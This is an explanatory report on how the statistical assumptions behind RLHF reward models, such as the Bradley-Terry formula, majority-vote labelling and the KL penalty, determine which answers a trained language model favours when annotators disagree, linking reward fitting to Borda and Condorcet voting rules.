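# How the assumed structure of a reward model shapes the values an AI system learns

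## How comparisons between answers become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that point it is about as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer, so developers train it further, in a phase called post-training. Nobody can write a formula that scores answers for many of the qualities developers want, such as a helpful tone or care with dangerous requests, so RLHF uses comparisons instead. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the ratings that model gives its answers.

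Turning choices into ratings requires a statistical model of how people choose. Two developers who apply different statistical models to the same choices can end up with systems that favour different answers, and the systems differ most where people disagree.

In this report, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. An annotator is a person, or a model standing in for one, that picks the better of two answers. The reward model is the function that gives each answer a single number, its score.

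### Collecting the comparisons

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT as the standard recipe. OpenAI first fine-tuned a model on roughly 10,000 example answers. It then trained a reward model on comparisons between answers to 33,000 prompts. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to raise the scores that the reward model gave the fine-tuned model's answers.

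Comparisons are attractive because people find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. But they only pick the answer they think is better, and sometimes both are wrong.

Annotators often give more information than the training uses. Many interfaces offer a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The scale in Anthropic's early work had eight grades and no midpoint, so annotators couldn't record a tie. Developers usually reduce the grade to a choice of A or B. Meta kept the strength of preference as an extra term when it trained Llama 2, but dropped the term for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at about $1, and sometimes above $10.

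Developers fit the reward model to a long list of triples, each holding a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. A triple doesn't record who the annotator was or how strongly they felt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent systems also take a majority vote over several annotators before any fitting starts. A 55–45 split then produces the same triple as a unanimous verdict.

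If there are enough triples and no such vote, we can estimate the preference probability P(y≻y'|x), the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers answer y to answer y' on prompt x.

### From choices to scores

The standard way to get from preference probabilities to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x,y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Then

P(y≻y'|x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

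The S-shaped curve σ is the logistic function, used here as the link function, which turns the difference between two scores into a preference probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 means 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every answer's score on a prompt doesn't change it.

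The odds that one answer beats another are e raised to the gap between their rewards, so adding gaps multiplies odds. Suppose one answer beats a middling answer 73% of the time, and the middling answer beats a poor one 73% of the time. The model then predicts that the best answer beats the poor one 88% of the time, even if nobody ever compared those two. This is a large part of the model's appeal, since annotators can only see a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. But the prediction assumes that people's preferences combine in this way, and they may not.

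The formula is much older than language models. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that each item's perceived quality varies from moment to moment and that a judge picks whichever item seems better at the time. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a curve called the probit relates the difference in average quality to the probability of each choice. Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the logistic model from an axiom about choice, roughly that the relative chance of picking one item over another does not depend on what else is on offer. The logistic and probit models usually fit data about equally well, so the choice between them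 has depended a good deal on analytic convenience. Paul Christiano and colleagues brought learning from comparisons to modern reinforcement learning in 2017, with people choosing between clips of a program playing Atari games.

A reward model for text is usually a copy of the language model with one small layer added, which turns the network's final internal state into a single number. Training adjusts the network to lower the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

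loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer is ahead by 1 and rises to 1.31 if the chosen answer is behind by 1. Ranking a pair wrongly by a wide margin raises the loss far more than ranking it correctly by the same margin lowers it.

Annotators disagree, so the same pair can appear in the data in both orders. For a single pair in isolation, if 75% of annotators pick the same answer, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 3, about 1.1, where the formula gives a probability of 75%. If the annotators are unanimous, no gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. Other comparisons in the data normally keep the gap finite. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition for finite scores: however one splits the items into two groups, each group has at least one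 win over the other.

### From scores to a policy

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to earn high scores without straying far from where it began. For prompts x from the training set and answers y from the policy π, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is the model before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

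This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. A little algebra turns the objective into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The policy appears only in the last term, and that term is at its best, zero, when π equals π*. So the ideal policy satisfies π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β): take the old probability of each answer and multiply it by an exponential in its score.

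The exponential can turn small differences in score into large differences in odds. A score gap of 1 multiplies the relative odds of two answers by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) folds the two stages into one. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the ideal policy for the score:

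r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The awkward constant Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the logistic loss gives

loss = −log σ(β·log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

DPO fits the policy directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, it did as well as or better than the usual two-stage method on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

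DPO changes the training procedure but still assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues show that under mild conditions every set of preferences the Bradley-Terry model can express has a matching policy, so DPO can represent the same preferences and has the same limits. DPO and reinforcement learning can still differ in practice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO learns from a fixed list of comparisons, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers, so DPO needs a list that covers far more of the possible answers.

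### Preference models in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, RLHF was the centrepiece of post-training. Lambert now describes it as one component among several, and says the main area of innovation is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether, for example, a maths result is correct or code passes its tests. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek reversed this emphasis with R1, running large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and using preference reward models at the end to improve responses to general requests.

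A language model can also take the annotator's place, at less than a cent per judgment. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known version, a model decides which of two answers better fits a written principle. This still produces a list of chosen and rejected answers, so the same reward model, with the same assumptions, can be trained on it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI comparisons are less noisy than human ones but more biased. Leading developers publish few details of how they mix the two, though Lambert says they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aims for behaviour that fits the values in its constitution.

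A newer approach is to have a judge model grade an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria often written for one prompt. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, presents rubrics as a structured alternative to both preference rewards and pass-or-fail checks. Rubrics can also be made from comparisons. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from labelled pairs, generates five candidate rubrics for each pair by default, and checks whether a rubric supports the recorded choice.

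Automatic checks have replaced learned preferences for much of the training in maths and code, where answers are usually either right or wrong. Learned preferences matter most for tone, helpfulness and contested requests. Annotators are also most likely to disagree in these areas, so the assumptions behind the scores matter more there than the smaller share of training based on learned preferences would suggest.

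### Four assumptions in one formula

A standard reward model combines four assumptions, though people often speak of "the Bradley-Terry assumption" as if there were only one. Someone who rejects one of the four may still accept the others.

The standard approach treats all annotators as one judge. A preference probability of 0.6 could mean that every annotator picks y six times in ten, or that 60% of annotators always pick y and 40% never do. Pooled comparisons look the same in both cases. Thurstone's model, in which a judge's impressions fluctuate, fits the first case, but the standard approach also applies it to the second. Halpern and colleagues describe how conflicting preferences are then treated as noisy observations of a shared truth. This problem is one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the model, such as who the annotator is or which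 criterion they applied.

If each answer has one score, an answer wins more than half its comparisons with another exactly when its score is higher, so majority preferences must form a single order. This rules out Condorcet cycles, in which a majority prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi note that such cycles do arise when different qualities dominate different comparisons.

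The logistic function σ turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Using it means assuming how quickly agreement grows with the gap, as well as how the answers are ordered. One can keep the scores and replace σ with any increasing curve F that treats the two answers symmetrically, so that F(t) = 1 − F(−t), such as Thurstone's probit.

A reward model's scoring function comes from a restricted set of functions. Developers cannot assign a separate score to every possible answer, so a network computes scores from the text. This lets the reward model rate answers nobody has compared, but it also means that two answers the network represents alike must get similar scores, even if annotators prefer one to the other.

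The main families of preference model differ in which of these they give up.

| Family | One judge | One score per answer | Logistic link | Restricted functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric reward models, including DPO | Keep | Keep | Keep, or swap for another fixed curve | Keep |
| Semiparametric estimation | Keep | Keep | Drop: estimate the curve from data | Usually keep |
| Fully nonparametric estimation | Keep | Drop | Drop | Loosen, for example to smooth functions |
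| General preference models | Keep | Drop: score pairs, not answers | Drop: there is no score gap to convert | Keep |
| Models of disagreement | Drop | Keep for each person or group | Usually keep | Keep |

The entries describe typical members of each family, and hybrids exist. A general preference model takes two answers and predicts the preference probability directly. Without a score to maximise, developers need another way to choose a policy, and one common proposal is to use the Nash equilibrium from game theory. The table also shows that the families can't be ranked from crude to sophisticated. A general preference model can represent a cycle but still treat a divided population as one judge. Models of disagreement can separate two groups, yet some still assume that preferences within each group follow a logistic model.

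### Misspecification and estimation error

A fitted reward model can be wrong in two different ways. Estimation error comes from having too few comparisons. If only ten annotators have compared a pair of answers, a true preference rate of 60% can easily show up as 40% or 80%. This error shrinks with more comparisons. Misspecification means that the chosen model cannot express the true preference probabilities, so some error remains even with unlimited data. The fitted model is then a compromise that depends partly on which pairs the developers chose to compare.

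Halpern and colleagues isolate the effect of the formula by studying an idealised case in which every preference probability is known and each answer can take any score, so neither scarce data nor a limited network can explain the results. In this case, the formula behaves like a voting rule that ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer from the pool (the Borda score).

Systematic bias in the labels is a third category, in which the fault lies in the data rather than the formula, but more comparisons from the same annotators would not help. If annotators favour long answers because they look thorough, even a perfectly specified model with unlimited data from them will learn to favour long answers.

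A small example makes the difference concrete, and it is one on which the competing views can each be tried. Suppose a prompt asks for advice on a divisive question and there are three answers. A gives a firm verdict, B lays out the considerations, and C declines to engage. Of the annotators, 60% want a verdict and rank A over B over C. The other 40% find the verdict objectionable and rank B over C over A. The preference probabilities are

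P(A≻B) = 0.6, P(A≻C) = 0.6, P(B≻C) = 1.

Each annotator in this population has a clear ranking and would repeat it every time, so the 0.6s come entirely from disagreement between people. The majority rank A first, and everyone else ranks it last. Every annotator ranks B above C, so B is nobody's last choice.

No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce these three numbers. B and C do equally well against A, which requires them to have equal scores, yet everyone prefers B to C, which requires an infinite gap between their scores. If annotators compare all three pairs, the fit still produces finite scores because the wins form a cycle: C sometimes beats A, A sometimes beats B, and B always beats C. But those scores imply the wrong probability for at least one pair, however many annotators take part.

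## The view that fitting a reward model is a form of voting

If developers fit Bradley-Terry scores to the three answers in this example, B gets the highest score. Yet 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, which makes A the Condorcet winner, the answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. The loss function ranks a list of considerations above the majority's favourite without anyone on the development team having to decide that it should.

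Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, offers an alternative to treating disagreement between annotators as noise. If annotators really disagree, there is no shared score to estimate, and any fit has to favour some of them over others. The loss function then works as a voting rule, which few people who train language models choose deliberately.

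### Solving the example

Suppose annotators compare each of the three pairs equally often, and there is no limit to the data. Write a, b and c for the scores. The average loss is lowest where its slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives

σ(a − b) + σ(a − c) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

σ(b − a) + σ(b − c) = 0.4 + 1 = 1.4

and a third equation, for C, that follows from these two. The solution puts B about 0.31 above A, and A about 1.24 above C.

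| Comparison | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

So the model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Every prediction is off by 18 points, because the errors have to cancel. The model underrates A against B and overrates it against C by the same amount, so A's average win rate is still correct at 60%. The averages for B (70%) and C (20%) are also correct. The fit matches the average win rates but not the results for individual pairs, and the scores follow the order of the averages.

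*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. If blue and red are the only options, blue wins by three votes to two. If green is added, red has the best average rank, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue and nobody ranks green first.

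### The Borda theorem

The average that decides the order is the Borda score, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule based on it in the eighteenth century. To define it exactly, fix a prompt and a pool of candidate answers, and let q(y) be the chance of drawing answer y from the pool. Developers draw both answers in a pair independently. Then

Borda(y) = Σ_z q(z)·P(y≻z),

where drawing y against itself counts as a tie, worth one half.

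The theorem covers the ideal case of known preference probabilities and unrestricted scores, provided the loss has a finite minimum. In that case r(y) > r(y') exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y'). Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The average loss is

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z q(y)·q(z)·P(y≻z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Each answer appears in this sum both as the winner and as the loser. Collecting the terms that contain r(y), the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is

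q(y)·Σ_z q(z)·[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)].

At the minimum this is zero for every answer in the pool, so

Σ_z q(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

The left side is the answer's average win rate according to the model, and the right side is its actual average win rate. If we define f(t) = Σ_z q(z)·σ(t − r(z)), the equation becomes f(r(y)) = Borda(y), with the same f for every answer. Since σ is strictly increasing, f is too, so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher fitted score.

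The cancellation in the derivative depends on the logistic curve. With another link function, such as Thurstone's probit, each term has an extra weight that varies with the score gap, so the fitted order may differ from the Borda order.

The proof also shows that the makeup of the pool can change which response wins. In the running example, Borda(B) − Borda(A) is 0.5·q(C) − 0.1, whatever the shares of A and B. So B wins if refusals make up more than a fifth of the pool, and A wins if they make up less. With the same annotators holding the same opinions, a team that filters out refusals before collecting comparisons could end up with a system that gives verdicts, while a team that leaves them in could end up with one that lays out considerations. The pool also affects average usefulness. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF can come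 close to the best achievable average when the pool matches what the model produced before RLHF.

Zermelo's 1929 chess paper in *Mathematische Zeitschrift* already contains the equation that matches predicted and actual average win rates. Bradley and Terry and several others rediscovered it, but they all assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to the theorem above. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result to RLHF and proved it for a loss with a small added penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite minimum.

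Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, point out that the theorem requires unrestricted reward functions, and that a reward model that is linear in an answer's features can't implement Borda's rule. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list further differences from an election. The possible answers are endless, each annotator sees only a few of them, the annotators may not represent the public, and the aim is to score answers that nobody has voted on. These are good reasons to doubt that any given reward model follows the Borda order closely, but they don't show that the fit is neutral. More data and a more flexible network bring the scores closer to the Borda order, not to the majority's.

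### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and his co-authors connect the theorem to the wider problem of hidden context. They give each answer y a utility u(y,z), where z is the hidden context. Once z is fixed, the annotator always picks the answer with the higher utility. The preference probability P(y≻y'|x) is then the share of contexts in which y has the higher utility.

This covers more than differences between people. The context could be the date, if annotators' preferences shift with the season and the model's input doesn't include the date. It could also be a random error of judgment, so Thurstone's fluctuating judge is a special case. Whatever the source, the reward model has to combine the preferences from all the contexts into one score per answer, and in the ideal case it does so by Borda's rule.

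One natural standard for comparison is average utility across contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by average utility if the deviations of each answer's utility from its average are independent across answers and all follow the same distribution, along with a mild technical condition. Normally distributed errors of judgment would meet these conditions. The running example doesn't, because the people who object to A are a fixed group with consistent opinions about all three answers.

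The main counterexample is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, and raises it by 10 units for each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grants then raises average utility by 1.2 units, but users prefer the answer without them in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave the grants out.

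A formula in the same paper shows why this happens. An answer's Borda score is the average of its percentiles in each person's ranking of all the answers in the pool. A low-income student can rank information about the grants no higher than first, however much it would change their life. Percentiles therefore don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always bad, since a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

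They prove that no method can recover average utility from the same data in every case, even with unlimited comparisons. In the running example, going from B to A pleases 60% of annotators and upsets 40%. This lowers average utility if the minority's loss is more than 1.5 times the majority's gain, and raises it if the loss is smaller, but both situations produce the same comparisons. So the Borda order can't be faulted simply for missing the option with the highest average utility, because any method that uses only comparisons can miss it.

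Two experiments support different parts of the account. In one, which used an artificial setting, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the answers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility was equal to its number. From 0.8 up, it was either double the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Average utility rises steadily throughout, but the Borda score falls from about 0.9 to 0.45 at the 0.8 mark, because the risky answers lose to nearly everything half the time. Standard preference learning closely tracked the Borda score, not average utility.

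The other experiment used real data from Anthropic's public comparisons, where one set of annotators had judged helpfulness and another harmlessness. The researchers trained three reward models and tested them on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time. With only harmlessness data, the figure was 4%, but that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts. With both sets combined, the figure was 25%, so adding the helpfulness data clearly made the model worse at rejecting harmful answers. Many ways of averaging two objectives could also produce this result, so the evidence for Borda's rule in particular comes from the artificial setting. As a remedy, the researchers propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer.

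### Taking the majority vote first

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that taking a majority vote before fitting a reward model changes the voting rule, although developers usually think of this step as removing noise.

The effect follows from the Borda theorem. Majority labels replace preference probabilities above one half with 1 and those below with 0. An answer's average win rate then becomes the share of other answers it beats in a majority vote, and ranking by that share is Copeland's rule. In the running example, A beats both B and C, and B beats only C, so A comes first. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always comes first under this rule.

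Strictly, no finite scores minimize the loss here, because A never loses in the relabelled data and the loss keeps falling as A's score rises. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty that makes the solution finite and leaves the order as A, B, C.

The system's behaviour on a divisive question can therefore depend on a data-cleaning step. In the example, the system gives a list of considerations if developers keep the annotators' individual choices, but if they take a majority vote, it gives a firm verdict that 40% of the annotators rank last.

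Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice. They argue that because most pairs have only one annotator, each observed preference is already 0 or 1, so the reward model will find the Condorcet winner if there is one. This is true of the recorded labels, but one person's choice may differ from the majority's. Suppose a different random annotator judges each pair in the running example. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. Otherwise the labels form a cycle and the scores tie. So A, the population's Condorcet winner, comes first less often than B. A network also learns from many similar prompts at once, and the labels on similar pairs will conflict. This moves the scores back towards average win rates, and so towards Borda.

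### The case for Borda's rule

A rule can be good even if nobody chose it. In the example, Borda's rule picks the only answer that nobody ranks last, and passes over one that 40% of annotators rank last. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. This is reasonable for a system that gives the same answer to millions of people who disagree. Ge and colleagues note that Borda's rule, in its ideal form, also respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it ranks the preferred answer higher.

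The economist Eric Maskin has recently offered a more general defence of Borda's rule. The usual objection to the rule is that a third option can reverse the order of two others, as green did with red and blue. This violates Kenneth Arrow's condition that society's ranking of two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two. Maskin replies that Arrow's condition is too strict, because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker condition, under which the ranking can also depend on how many options each voter places between the two. Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies this condition together with Arrow's other conditions and a few standard requirements.

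In the running example, the majority rank nothing between A and B, while the minority rank C between B and A. Borda's rule therefore counts the minority's preference as twice as strong as the majority's. B wins because this ratio is above 1.5, the point beyond which B gives the higher average utility.

This defence is harder to apply to language models than to elections. Every voter in an election sees the same fixed list of candidates, whereas the answers in a comparison pool are whatever the developers happened to sample. The number of answers ranked between two others therefore depends on the sampling as much as on how strongly anyone feels. If refusals are rare in the pool, the minority's objection to A hardly registers as strong, even though those annotators object just as much.

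Another complaint is that rewarding broad acceptability favors bland answers. An answer that everybody finds tolerable can outscore one that many people love and some dislike. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the classic criticism of Borda's rule. An and Du (2026) suggest in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a Borda-like loss may be one reason models come across as a safe average. This hypothesis is plausible, but instructions to annotators and developers' own caution would also push models toward blandness.

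Borda's rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If the majority in the example want A to win, some of them can claim to prefer C to B, which lowers B's average. With equal sampling, A wins if just over a fifth of all annotators do this. Dai and Fleisig think such tactics matter less in RLHF than in elections, because the number of possible answers is so large and the outcome is a scoring function instead of a single winner. A coordinated group working on one known topic would be a more realistic worry than an ordinary annotator, who knows little about what else is in the pool.

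### How policy training magnifies a small gap

B's lead over A in the example is small, but the KL penalty determines how much more often the trained model gives B. If the starting model gives each of the three answers a third of the time and β is 1, the ideal policy gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With the same annotators' opinions and the same reward model, lowering β to 0.1 makes the ideal policy give B over 95% of the time and A less than 5%.

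*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers as *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, calls this problem "preference collapse" when training discards minority preferences almost entirely. In its simplest example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A perfectly accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, and a policy that maximises reward with no penalty then produces that answer every time. With a penalty weight β of 0.01 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the policy would still produce it 98% of the time.

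A strong penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it ties the policy to a starting model that was never balanced. Suppose the starting model favours A over B by 99 to 1. With β at 1, B's lead in the reward model only cuts those odds to 73 to 1, so users will almost never see B. The scores determine which answers become more likely than they were in the starting model, but those answers can still be rare. Xiao and colleagues show that this bias remains even with a perfect reward model, and that replacing the KL divergence with other standard measures of distance doesn't remove it.

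They looked for the effect in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt they generated two answers at random and compared their probabilities. The starting models usually gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra word lowers the probability of an answer. This weakens the result as evidence about minority views. The same opinion can be worded in many ways, so a large gap in probability between two particular wordings doesn't mean an equally large gap between the opinions they express.

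Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that the ideal policy gives each answer with probability proportional to e raised to its score. Used alone, this reward made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, because nearly all possible strings of text are meaningless and the reward model had never learned to reject them. The text stayed fluent when the variety term applied only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. By a measure the researchers devised, this version also brought the policy 29% closer to the reward model's preferences on Llama-2-7B and 41% closer on OPT-1.3B.

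However, matching the reward model also reproduces its errors. In the running example, this remedy would produce C 11% of the time, although every annotator prefers B to C. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proposes a different target, in which each group's favourite appears in proportion to the group's size. A would then appear 60% of the time, B 40%, and C never. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these comparisons cannot produce this distribution, with or without majority labels, because a preference probability of 0.6 does not show which annotators agree with each other.

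## The view that a single score is good enough

In the running example, the preference probabilities implied by the fitted scores are all off by 18 points. Defenders of the standard method can accept this error and still recommend the method. Developers use a reward model to find good answers, and a score can identify them even if the percentages it implies are wrong. A score also makes better use of scarce data.

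### Learning scores from very few comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model suits tournaments, in which each player plays many games. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that players in reward modelling play far fewer. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling, every answer is a separate player, and most play once. A million answers then come with half a million comparisons, but estimating a million separate scores from random pairings takes at least roughly 14 million comparisons.

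The usual solution is to compute the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the prompt and answer together. Each comparison then also provides information about similar answers, much as sports analysts can rate a new team from its players.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way converges on the true preference probabilities, and on the true scores up to an added constant. The proof assumes that a true score exists, that it varies smoothly with the embedding, and that developers seldom compare pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

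n^(−(1+α)s / ((1+α)s + d)),

where n is the number of comparisons, s measures how smooth the true score is, d is the length of the embedding, and α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when near-certain outcomes are rarer. Embeddings are long. With d = 1,000, s = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is −4/1,004, and a million times as many comparisons would lower the bound by about 5%. Real reward models presumably learn much faster than this, because actual answers occupy a small and orderly part of the space of embeddings. The theorem is reassuring about where training ends up if a true score exists, but it gives developers little idea of how much data they need.

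The Bradley-Terry model can hold exactly even when annotators disagree, and Sun and colleagues describe one such case. Each answer has a true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. If the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same spread for every answer, the population's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, even if each annotator would always repeat the same choice. The running example is far from this case, because 40% of annotators share an objection to A.

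### Getting only the order right

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that it ranks answers in the same order as their true utility. They have in mind uses such as best-of-N sampling, where a developer generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Two reward models that agree on the order will pick the same answer, even if their scores differ.

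If only the order of the scores matters, developers don't need the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, the answer that won and the answer that lost. They then train an ordinary classifier to predict from a prompt and a single answer whether that answer won, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. Developers can use any standard classifier, including decision trees.

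In effect, the classifier estimates each answer's Borda score directly. If annotators compare each pair in the running example equally often, its log-odds are 0.85 for B, 0.41 for A and −1.39 for C, so B comes first again. The order-consistency argument can't show whether this ranking is right, because it assumes a true order, and this population has no single utility to define one.

Getting the order of the responses right is also not quite enough when developers train with a KL penalty, because the ideal policy then depends on the size of the gaps between scores. With β at 1 and a starting model that gives A, B and C equal probability, the classifier's scores lead to 57% B, 37% A and 6% C, while the Bradley-Terry scores lead to 51% B, 38% A and 11% C. The classifier's gaps here are all about 1.4 times as large, so a developer could compensate by raising β. If a method stretched some gaps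 much more than others, no single value of β would correct for it.

The paper includes a formal guarantee about order, but its conditions are demanding. In one version, the reward model must agree with the annotators on 99.75% of comparisons. The share of pairs it orders correctly is then at least 75% minus the share on which annotators are right less than about 97% of the time. Annotators who disagree on about a quarter of their comparisons are far less consistent than this requires.

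The experiments are more informative. Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 of them, using answers from six models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning) to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They simulated the annotators with an existing "golden" reward model, whose scores they treated as true. The simulated annotator picked the better of two answers more reliably when the gap between their scores was wide. They varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38% and the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. To test a reward model, they used it to choose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt and recorded the golden score of the chosen answer.

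The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as labels got noisier. But the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With 28–30% wrong, the classifiers did better at every amount of data.

The Bradley-Terry loss did worse on noisy labels because of estimation error, not misspecification. The simulated annotators followed a true Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of each choice was the logistic function of the score gap after the gap was multiplied by a constant that set the noise. The loss therefore had the right formula. Sun and colleagues suggest that an answer's overall win rate is easier to learn because it varies less than the probabilities for individual pairs. The experiments don't test how either method handles a population with divided preferences, because one golden reward model supplied every label.

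Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt. This seems to be because two random answers to one prompt are often about equally good. When the researchers deliberately paired answers of middling quality, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt comparisons still worked. When they paired the best of ten answers with the worst, the advantage of cross-prompt comparisons shrank. A golden reward model can easily rate a poem against a tax explanation, but people may not be able to do so consistently.

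### When recorded votes respect the majority

Xiao and colleagues defend standard training for a different reason. They argue that it finds the Condorcet winner because most pairs have a single annotator. Their theorem requires exactly one vote on every pair of answers to a prompt. The fitted scores then rank first any answer that won all its recorded votes, and if the votes contain no cycle, the scores reproduce the whole order the votes imply.

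Many public datasets meet the condition because they have only two answers per prompt, but the theorem then guarantees only that the answer that won the one comparison scores higher. With more answers, developers have to compare every pair equally often. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the order of the fitted scores can differ from the majority's ranking when some pairs get more comparisons than others.

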